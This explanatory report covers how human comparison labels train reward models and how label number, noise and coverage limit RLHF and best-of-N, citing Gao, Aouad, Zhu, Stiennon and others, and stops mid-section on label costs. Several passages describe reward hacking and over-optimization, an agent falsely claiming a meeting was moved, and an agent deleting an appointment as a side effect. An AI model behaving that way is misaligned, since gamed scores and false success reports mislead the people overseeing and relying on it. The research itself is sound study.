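# Reward models trained on human annotations: how the number and quality of labels limit the alignment of AI agents

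## How human judgments become an agent's training signal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another AI system. Developers train it on human judgments, usually about which of two outputs is better, and then use its scores to train the other system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It was central to teaching language models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT to follow instructions, and developers now also use it on agents, which are language models that act for a user by running code, browsing the web or sending messages.

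Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt the system makes, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula to compute it. A chess program can check whether it won, but no comparable rule can score an email for tact. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, treats human preference data as the substitute for this missing formula. People cannot score every attempt themselves because training requires too many scores. In the recipe of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, each training step covers 128 prompts with 16 outputs each, so 2,048 outputs need scores before the next step can begin. A reward model does this scoring after learning from a much smaller number of human judgments.

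### From two drafts to a score

Suppose a user tells an agent to move Thursday's client meeting to Friday. The agent reads the calendar, finds that the meeting clashes with an oncology appointment, and could send either of two emails. Draft A apologizes and proposes meeting on Friday at ten. Draft B is the same email but gives the oncology appointment as the reason. An annotator reads both and picks A. That choice is a label (or annotation), and the two drafts and the label make up a comparison.

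*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of human judgments about what agents disclose. Annotators marked whether each of two agent messages leaked private information or left out something the task needed, chose the better message, and explained their choice in writing.

Annotators compare answers instead of writing the ideal email because people find comparing much easier, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Developers first use human-written examples to give the model a reasonable starting point, then collect comparisons, and finally apply reinforcement learning.

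To turn comparisons into scores, most developers rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of a person preferring a to b depends only on the gap between the two qualities:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal qualities give a probability of one half, and a large gap pushes it towards 0 or 1. The reward model's job is to estimate r. During training, its penalty (the loss) on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's choice:

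loss = −log P(preferred output beats the other)

Suppose the reward model scores draft A at 1.2 and draft B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model's probability that a person prefers A is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to widen the gap. At a gap of 3, the probability would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05.

Now suppose the annotator was tired and clicked B by mistake. With the same scores, the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes the gap in the wrong direction about 2.7 times as hard as the correct label would have pushed it in the right direction, because the push is proportional to the probability the model gave the opposite label. Such errors are one form of label noise, and the share of comparisons in which the annotator picks the wrong output is called the flip rate.

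The formula uses only the differences between scores, as both Liu and colleagues and Lambert stress, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing and a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. If both drafts went to the wrong client, the comparison would not reveal it. Lambert also notes that developers mostly reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly annotators preferred one draft. Meta used the size of the preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

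The number of comparisons can also overstate how much information a dataset contains. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. These comparisons all concern one prompt and overlap heavily, so they provide far less information than 36 comparisons on separate prompts would.

### Scalar models, generative models and prompted judges

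The classic reward model is scalar, meaning that it returns a single number, such as 0.2 for draft B, with no explanation. Its builders take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that turns the model's internal summary of the text into a score.

A generative reward model can still write text, so it might produce a few sentences of reasoning about whether the client needs to know of the appointment, then a verdict for draft A. Developers can train it on human preferences, as they do a scalar model. The generative reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new answer is better. Its developers trained it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above.

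An LLM judge also writes a verdict, but it is an ordinary language model with grading instructions in its prompt, not one trained specially for the job. The prompt that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, includes instructions to be impartial and to ignore the length and order of the answers. Such instructions do not work reliably, so Tamber and colleagues have their judge score every pair in both orders and average the results.

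Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to trail existing ones on reward-model benchmarks, but *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several 2025 studies as evidence that generative models generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones and so give a policy less to exploit. These claims are partly about different things, since a reward model can do well on a fixed test and still fail when another model trains against it. Developers' reports from late 2025 and 2026 that give details of their reward models mostly describe a switch to generative ones.

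### From scores to a changed policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which doesn't change the agent's weights. The agent writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the agent sends the one with the top score. With N = 16, the drafts will usually include one like A, and a decent reward model will give it the top score.

Reinforcement learning changes the agent, called the policy here. The policy writes several drafts for each of many tasks, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring drafts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After enough rounds, the agent routinely leaves medical details out of its emails, even in situations that no annotator saw.

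A policy can wander a long way in the course of this, so developers often limit how far it may move from its starting point. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the outputs the new policy produces, work out how much likelier each has become than it was at the start, and average the logarithms. At a divergence of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a typical output has become about seven times as likely as before. A KL budget is a cap on this distance. In practice developers more often charge for it, and train the policy to maximize

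average reward − τ × KL divergence from the starting model

where τ sets the price. Liu and colleagues give the purpose: without such a restraint, the policy may drift into exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Not everyone pays for the restraint. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training runs with no KL penalty at all.

Best-of-N also shifts the agent's behaviour, by a KL divergence of exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 nats for 16 drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. These figures do not carry over to reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so the same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of training under the two methods.

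Over-optimization occurs when a policy is trained so hard against a reward model that its score rises while its output gets worse. Suppose the reward model has seen many comparisons in which the draft with fewer personal details won. It may have learned, roughly, that less is better. A policy trained hard against it will write shorter and shorter emails, until it tells the client that Thursday is off without proposing Friday. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. In over-optimization, the policy's score improves on new tasks too, but the score is an imperfect measure of what the policy should do.

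To measure the effect without paying for huge numbers of human labels, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of the human. Its scores, the gold reward, counted as the truth, and its verdicts trained smaller reward models. They then optimized against the small models and watched the gold reward. It climbed at first and later fell. For best-of-N the curve followed

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

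where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, and any further optimization does harm.

Selection is part of the explanation. If a score is true quality plus random error, choosing the output with the highest score partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of the apparent gain is real. But Gao and colleagues point out that such errors would only slow the improvement, never reverse it. The reversal has to come from something else, such as errors that grow as the policy moves towards outputs unlike those people labelled.

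The KL penalty is popular, but sources disagree on how much it helps. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit in their experiments. The penalty worked much like stopping the training early and did not change the best gold reward available at each distance. They warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

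### Checking a reward model against people

Human labels serve two easily confused purposes. Some train the reward model, while others are held out to test whether the finished model agrees with people. A gold label is one that the testers have checked carefully and treat as correct.

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. A perfect model would not necessarily get 100%, because people are inconsistent. In the email example, if the true gap between the drafts' scores is 1, 27% of annotators will pick B, so a reward model with exactly the right scores will match a randomly chosen annotator only 73% of the time.

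Test sets can have fewer labels than training sets, but the labels need to be more accurate. One wrong training label may have little effect among thousands of others, but a wrong test label counts against a reward model that got the answer right. Tamber and colleagues therefore gathered at least two annotations for each of their 1,150 training items and at least three for each of their 200 test items. Even so, with only 200 test comparisons, a measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way.

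Some checks are much smaller. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an automated judge as its reference, on the grounds that dense human feedback throughout training is infeasible. To validate the judge, two authors divided up the outputs from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps and scored them. The judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is decent evidence that the judge gets typical outputs about right, but a sample this small could easily miss rare failures.

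To find out how consistent people are with one another, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each mark half of all emails as leaking private information would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 78% of the time, kappa is (0.78 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.56, which means their agreement is a little over halfway from chance to perfect. The leak labels in *PrivacyAlign* have nearly the same values, with 78.4% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.558.

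Kappa can be misleading when one answer is rare. The same annotators marked only 16.5% of messages as leaving out something the task needed. Two people who marked messages at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time, mostly because both left the box blank. Raw agreement on these labels was 75.8%, close to the figure for leaks, but kappa was only 0.12. A low kappa on a rare problem may reflect its rarity as much as any confusion among the annotators.

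### Why labels are scarce for agents

Comparing two agent trajectories takes an annotator far longer than comparing two chatbot answers, because a trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions, their results and its reasoning. The email in the example is the last entry in such a record. In *PrivacyAlign*, between 3 and 14 tool calls come before each message, but the annotators saw only the two messages. This kept the work manageable, but it meant that they mostly recognized an omission because the other message contained the missing item. If both drafts had failed to mention Friday, an annotator might well have missed it.

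The text an annotator reads also doesn't always show whether the agent succeeded. The agent may report that it has moved a meeting when the calendar still shows the old day. An annotator who reads the agent's closing message without checking the calendar will tend to give credit for work that never happened. Automated graders can make the same mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes a judge that ignores the agent's claim of success and gives a reward only if repeated queries all return the same verdict.

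A label on an agent's final output can miss harmful side effects. An agent might send a perfect email but delete an oncology appointment along the way to resolve a scheduling conflict. A label on the email alone would be positive. To catch the deletion, someone has to review the agent's steps, and labeling every step multiplies the work. Process reward models, which score individual steps, need these step-level labels.

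### Tests, rubrics and AI-generated labels in 2026

Because of these costs, developers use human labels sparingly and use other signals where they can. Programs check the results when possible. For example, unit tests can check a software agent's code without an annotator. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. In its experiments, training on one set of expert-built software tasks raised the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%.

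Tests are also limited because they check only the finished code, not how the agent produced it. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a generative reward model that grades software agents against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Using these grades to choose training examples encouraged good working practices and improved results on held-out tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its models, describes giving up scalar reward models for tasks that no program can check. Rubrics guide the training, and the model being trained also serves as the generative reward model that grades the trajectories. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a minimal set of varied human annotations. AI-generated labels can cover even more data. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), another NVIDIA model, a pipeline that used an LLM judge to check simulated customer-service conversations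 produced 279,116 of them, while *PrivacyAlign* has 3,516 human annotations.

People still provide some of the judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of its crowd workers. Human judgment is now concentrated where automatic checks can't be used, and a small number of human labels may be the basis for a very large number of automated verdicts.

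### Two links in a chain

The number and quality of human labels limit an agent's alignment only if the labels limit how well a reward model can distinguish good behaviour from bad, and the reward model in turn limits how well the agent learns to behave. Either condition can fail. For example, more labels may add little if annotators disagree about the standard, or if the underlying language model has already learned most of it from earlier training. DeepSeek's report suggests the latter for its own models.

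The link from reward model to agent is less reliable. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because it measures a learned model against data that only partly captures human wishes. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), citing a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, describes reward models trained on preferences as brittle proxies for the quality of the resulting policy. For example, two reward models for the email agent could each have a pairwise accuracy of 90%, with one making its mistakes at random and the other always erring in favour of emails that are too short. They would score the same on a test set, but an agent trained hard against the second would learn to leave things out.

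## Mathematical limits on what a number of comparisons can buy, tested with simulated annotators

Measuring how much extra comparisons help requires training reward models on datasets of many sizes, optimizing against each one, and then measuring the true quality of the resulting outputs. With human annotators, every round requires new labels. To avoid collecting these, Gao and colleagues simulated the annotator with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. In each pair of outputs, the one to which this model gave the higher score, called the gold reward, always counted as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The experimenters used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept 10,000 for testing.

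One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-10, a small proxy reward model selected "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With best-of-100, it selected a confused answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. With best-of-30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. The gold reward fluctuates like this on single questions, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

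For best-of-N, that curve is the parabola in the previous section. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found a different one:

gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is again the square root of the KL divergence, and logarithms are natural. This curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls more gently than a parabola. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

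They had less success with dataset size. As expected, more comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimization, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. To check whether these proxies needed more training, the experimenters trained them on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons to 0.655. So the proxies needed more distinct comparisons, and repeating the same ones barely helped.

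The threshold of 2,000 comparisons may not apply to other models. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass it, but Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI. Their proxies also started from GPT-3 models, and a stronger starting model may need fewer labels. They gave no formula for the effect of additional comparisons above the threshold. The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, but much less smoothly with the number of comparisons.

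### A ceiling that rises with the logarithm of the data

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes the missing formula, starting from a very simple model. The model has a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer gets M comparisons, on pairs chosen before anyone knows the rewards or the prompt.

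The starting policy picks a relevant response without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the labels, but it has a KL budget of K. Its gain is its average true reward minus μ, and the theorem puts a ceiling on this gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M, and whichever is lower applies.

The limit from K rests on a standard inequality. For any function f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus log(average of exp(f) under the starting policy). Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, the reward is a normal draw, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

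gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). This matches the first part of Gao's best-of-N curve, where the gold reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

M limits the policy's gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Since the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response, so picking one gives an average reward of μ. The policy can therefore improve on μ only by picking a response that appeared in a comparison, and on average no more than 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt.

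Now suppose that the labels revealed the exact reward of every compared response. The policy could then pick the best relevant one. Let Z be the amount by which that response beats μ, or zero if none does. The exponential of the largest value is never more than the sum of all the exponentials, so

average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and again choosing the best t gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Real labels carry much less information than exact rewards, so the limit also holds for noisy labels.

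The logarithm reflects how rare extreme values are in a normal distribution. The best of 10 draws lies 1.5σ above the mean on average, the best of 100 lies 2.5σ above it, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.2σ above it. If the KL budget is large enough not to matter, the theorem gives these ceilings:

| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90σ | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 3.26σ |
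| 100,000 | 4.94σ | 3.90σ |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 14% if every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), and by about 32% if only one in a hundred is (p = 0.01). Doubling the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons at p = 1 would take about eight trillion comparisons. p and the number of comparisons, M, affect the ceiling only through their product, so 100,000 comparisons at p = 0.01 have the same ceiling as 1,000 at p = 1.

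Aouad and colleagues construct a method for getting near the ceiling. Given a budget of M comparisons, it takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once. With M = 1,000, this means 44 responses and 946 comparisons, which yield a complete ranking if the labels are exact. If the labels are noisy, the share of comparisons that each response wins gives an approximate ranking, and the errors average out as the set grows. For large datasets and budgets, the method comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The gap is wider for small ones, where the best of 44 draws averages 2.2σ, against a ceiling of 3.9σ.

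In this model, the gain depends heavily on which pairs the developer compares. If the 1,000 comparisons were instead made on 1,000 separate pairs, the labels would identify the winner of each pair but not the best of the winners. The gain would be 0.56σ, the average advantage of the better of two draws over the mean, and adding more separate pairs would not raise it.

### How large a KL budget the data can support

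The limits from K and M are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), so Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow in line with log(pM). A budget that grows more slowly leaves information in the labels unused, and one that grows faster risks over-optimization. At p = 0.01, 1,000 comparisons would support a budget of about 3.0 nats, equivalent to best-of-56, and 10,000 would support 5.3 nats, or best-of-545.

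Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the advice covers only how fast to raise the budget, and a developer still has to find a starting value by experiment. The theorem also doesn't imply that rewards will fall when the budget is too large. An ideal proxy would score each response at its average true reward given the labels. A policy optimized against such a proxy would, on average, get exactly the reward the proxy predicted, and extra budget would neither help nor hurt. The fall that Gao and others observed comes from proxies that don't meet this ideal.

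### Testing the formula with a larger simulated annotator

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a newer version of Gao's simulation. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, served as the annotator. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, a fixed policy generated 600 responses, which formed 300 separate pairs.

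The experimenters trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used each proxy to select the response it scored highest out of N, for many values of N. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

A second optimization method gave each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score, instead of picking one response. This approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally reach.

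The next step was to fit these peaks with a curve of the form a + b × f(M), using four candidates for f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve accounts for, in four of the ten settings:

| Setting | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B proxy, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B proxy, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
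| 1.7B proxy, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B proxy, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results are clearly evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't show whether √log M or log M is the better description. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as √log M with exact labels and very slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √log M when the labels were exact. Each curve is based on only ten trained models, and √log M and log M have nearly the same shape over this range. If both curves agreed at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, their predictions for the total improvement at 30 million would differ by only about 10%, so a developer deciding whether to buy more labels would reach much the same conclusion from either.

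For the noisy runs, the experimenters drew each label at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula and the gold scores, so 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the exact ones. The peaks still followed roughly the same curve, as the theorem for noisy labels predicts, but R² was between 0.947 and 0.963. The range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract therefore covers only the runs with exact labels.

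The experiment supports the shape of the curve better than it supports the explanation. In the theorem, labels carry no information about responses that nobody compared. The test prompts and all the responses to them were new, so the theorem, taken literally, would rule out any gain. The proxies still achieved gains because they learned features of good responses that carry over between prompts. The theory represents this kind of learning only through the single number p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized measure of overlap between prompts. The true rewards were also not quite normally distributed. For all four prompts that the researchers examined closely, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side.

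Datasets with more comparisons also had more prompts. The smallest had 600 comparisons on two prompts, while the largest covered all 1,000 prompts. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one step and the largest 500. Gao's test with repeated data suggests that extra steps alone do little. The variety of prompts is a more serious alternative explanation, since 300 more comparisons on a prompt already in the dataset might have helped much less than 300 on a new one.

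### Why coverage matters as well as count

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows why the number of comparisons can be a poor guide to a reward model's accuracy. The paper assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the output, and that the reward model estimates the weights. If the model is trained in the usual way, by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, its error shrinks in proportion to √(number of features / number of comparisons). But this guarantee applies only to features, or combinations of features, on which the compared outputs differed. Comparisons that vary a feature are said to cover it.

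They prove the point with a small counterexample, which fits the email to the client from the previous section. Suppose that giving the medical reason changes the true reward by −1 and that apologizing changes it by +0.1. There are four possible drafts:

| Draft | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1. Medical reason and apology | −0.9 |
| 2. Medical reason only | −1.0 |
| 3. Neither | 0 |
| 4. Apology only | 0.1 |

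All comparisons but one are between drafts 1 and 2. The other is between drafts 2 and 3, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 27% chance that the annotator picks draft 2, the worse one. If that happens, the reward model will rate giving the medical reason as good, because this one label is all the evidence it has. The agent will then choose draft 1 or 2 and get at least one point less reward than it would with draft 4. Another 10,000 comparisons of drafts 1 and 2 would not correct the mistake, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 however many are added.

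A more cautious method, called pessimism, succeeds with the same labels. It considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, works out the lowest reward each draft might have, and picks the draft for which this lowest value is highest. Drafts 1 and 2 do badly because the weight on the medical reason rests on a single label and might be very low. Draft 4 does well, even though no annotator saw it, because it differs from draft 3 only in the apology, and the many comparisons of drafts 1 and 2 give a precise estimate of an apology's value.

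For the cautious method, the loss is at most a constant times

√(number of features / number of comparisons) × coverage term

The coverage term is large when the comparisons give little information about the features of the best policy's outputs. If it doubles, the developer needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. In a small simulation of the four-option example, with 10 to 500 comparisons, the plain method kept choosing badly while the cautious method's loss shrank towards zero.

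Their analysis also covers whole trajectories. An annotator's choice then depends on the total reward over all steps, so one label gives information only about the difference between two totals. If one run contains a rude message and the other deletes a file, the developer can't tell from the label how much weight each mistake carries. To learn both weights, the developer needs other comparisons in which the mistakes occur in different combinations.

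These guarantees are weaker for real reward models. When the reward is not a weighted sum of fixed features, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data. The cautious method is also hard to carry out exactly with a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest the KL penalty as a rough substitute, because it keeps the policy close to the kinds of outputs that annotators have compared.

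Later theory still depends on coverage. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) analyses the case where the prompts are too few to span all the features. Nobody can then recover the true weights, but the policy's loss can still fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, provided that new prompts gradually cover the missing features. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reviews results in which the loss falls faster, in inverse proportion to the sample size, so doubling the samples halves the loss. Those results count the KL penalty as part of the goal, so they measure loss against a less demanding target, and the bound still includes a coverage term.

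### Cautious selection in practice

The same problem arises in best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define coverage by how much more often an ideal policy would produce its outputs than the starting policy does. If the ideal draft turns up once in 100 tries, coverage is 100. They prove that no selection method can guarantee a loss below

¼ × √(coverage × mean squared error of the reward model)

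With a coverage of 100 and a typical error of 0.01, the limit is 0.025. A more accurate reward model lowers it, and so does a starting policy that already produces good drafts fairly often.

Best-of-N generally cannot reach this limit. A larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a good draft, but it also adds more of the rare drafts that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Huang and colleagues prove that the second effect can outweigh the first once N is large enough. Their alternative picks among the drafts above a cutoff, with a probability that rises only in proportion to the score, so a single freak score can't determine the choice. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the alternative's accuracy held steady.

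*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into the reward model itself and then trains language models with reinforcement learning. The policy trained against an ordinary reward model did much worse without a KL penalty than with one, but the policy trained against the pessimistic model did better without it, apparently because the penalty ruled out some good policies. Gao's finding that the penalty works like early stopping is compatible with this result if the unpenalized run against the ordinary model went past its peak.

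Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same in every round, the final gold reward rises by β × d × log k. They did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

### What simulated annotators cannot show

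The theorem and experiment of Aouad and colleagues both assume that the developer fixes the pairs in advance. A developer who uses earlier labels to choose the next pair may do better. With exact labels, a knockout tournament finds the best of 1,001 responses in 1,000 comparisons, for a gain of 3.2σ instead of 2.2σ at p = 1.

The experiment also never trained a policy. Both best-of-N and reweighting select among responses the starting policy already wrote, and the largest N of 8,192 corresponds to only about 8 nats. Reinforcement learning can move a policy towards outputs it would almost never have written before, where comparisons are scarcest and the proxy is least reliable. The prompts were also opening messages to a chatbot, so the results provide no direct evidence about long agent trajectories.

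The largest gap in these simulations is that no human labelled anything. The gold reward is by definition what the developer wants. Gao and colleagues point out that real annotators sometimes choose an output that only appears to match their intent, and that their own experiments cannot capture the resulting over-optimization.

A simulated annotator that agrees well with people can still mislead. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared human labels with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as an individual human did (66%). Optimizing too hard made the outputs worse with human labels, but not with GPT-4's labels in the range tested. GPT-4's labels also made best-of-1,024 look much better than reinforcement learning. With human labels, reinforcement learning did better, winning 55% of comparisons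 against a common reference model, while best-of-1,024 won 51%.

The decline reappeared when Dubois and colleagues replaced the single prompt with 13 varied simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, so a policy can exploit it sooner. But the gold reward also fell with Gao's simulated annotator, whose labels were always consistent, so consistency does not fully remove the problem.

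## Experiments that vary how many real human labels are used

Researchers must pay annotators to measure the effect of more human labels, so these experiments provide less evidence than simulations do. Four papers from 2017 to 2022 provide most of the early figures. Over that period, datasets grew from hundreds of labels to hundreds of thousands, and the tasks became much broader.

### Early datasets and the value of a doubling

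In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. With 700 labels per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were mixed, with 5,500 labels per game. A hopping robot also learned to do backflips from 900 labels, which the researchers provided in less than an hour.

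Christiano and colleagues' tasks were narrow. The true reward in the robot tasks was a simple function of distances, positions and velocities, whereas Gao's simulated reward models scored text and were barely more accurate than chance after 2,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues plotted the agent's true reward, not the reward model's accuracy, for several numbers of simulated labels. In the robot tasks, a human label was typically worth between half and one simulated label. In the Atari games, human labels often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. These ratios are rough because each human result comes from a single training run.

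The timing of the labels also mattered. When the experimenters used only labels collected at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) studied a single language task, summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (roughly 35 words). They collected 64,832 comparisons and trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 of them. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added only about 3 points. Each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8 points. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was approaching the accuracy of a single human, which left little room for improvement.

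InstructGPT covered far more kinds of task, including story writing, brainstorming and question answering. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model. Each prompt had four to nine ranked outputs, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. The paper has no curve of accuracy against data size, but it does show a problem caused by the overlap between comparisons on one prompt. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training step solved this.

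At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let crowdworkers talk to a model about anything they liked and choose between two replies at each turn. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. Another 44,000 came from conversations in which the workers tried to provoke harmful replies. For the helpfulness data, accuracy roughly followed

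accuracy = 0.72 + 0.007 × log(parameters / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(comparisons / 80,000)

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm. Doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage point if the logarithm is natural, which is close to Stiennon's figure, but only about 0.5 if the base is 10. Both papers describe accuracy growing with the logarithm of the data, much like the √log M curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted to simulated rewards, though accuracy and reward are different quantities.

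Bai's formula does not hold generally. Bai and colleagues read the curve off a single pass through the data instead of training a separate model for each dataset size. When they trained on Stiennon's summaries, the pattern changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Their reward models also became less accurate when both replies had high scores, which is not visible in average accuracy. This matters for training because a policy produces more of these replies as it improves. Partly for this reason, they collected 22,000 of the comparisons on outputs from policies that they updated about once a week.

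### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

The price of a label depends on how much the annotator has to read or watch. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. Labelling Stiennon's training set took thousands of hours, which implies about two minutes or more per comparison.

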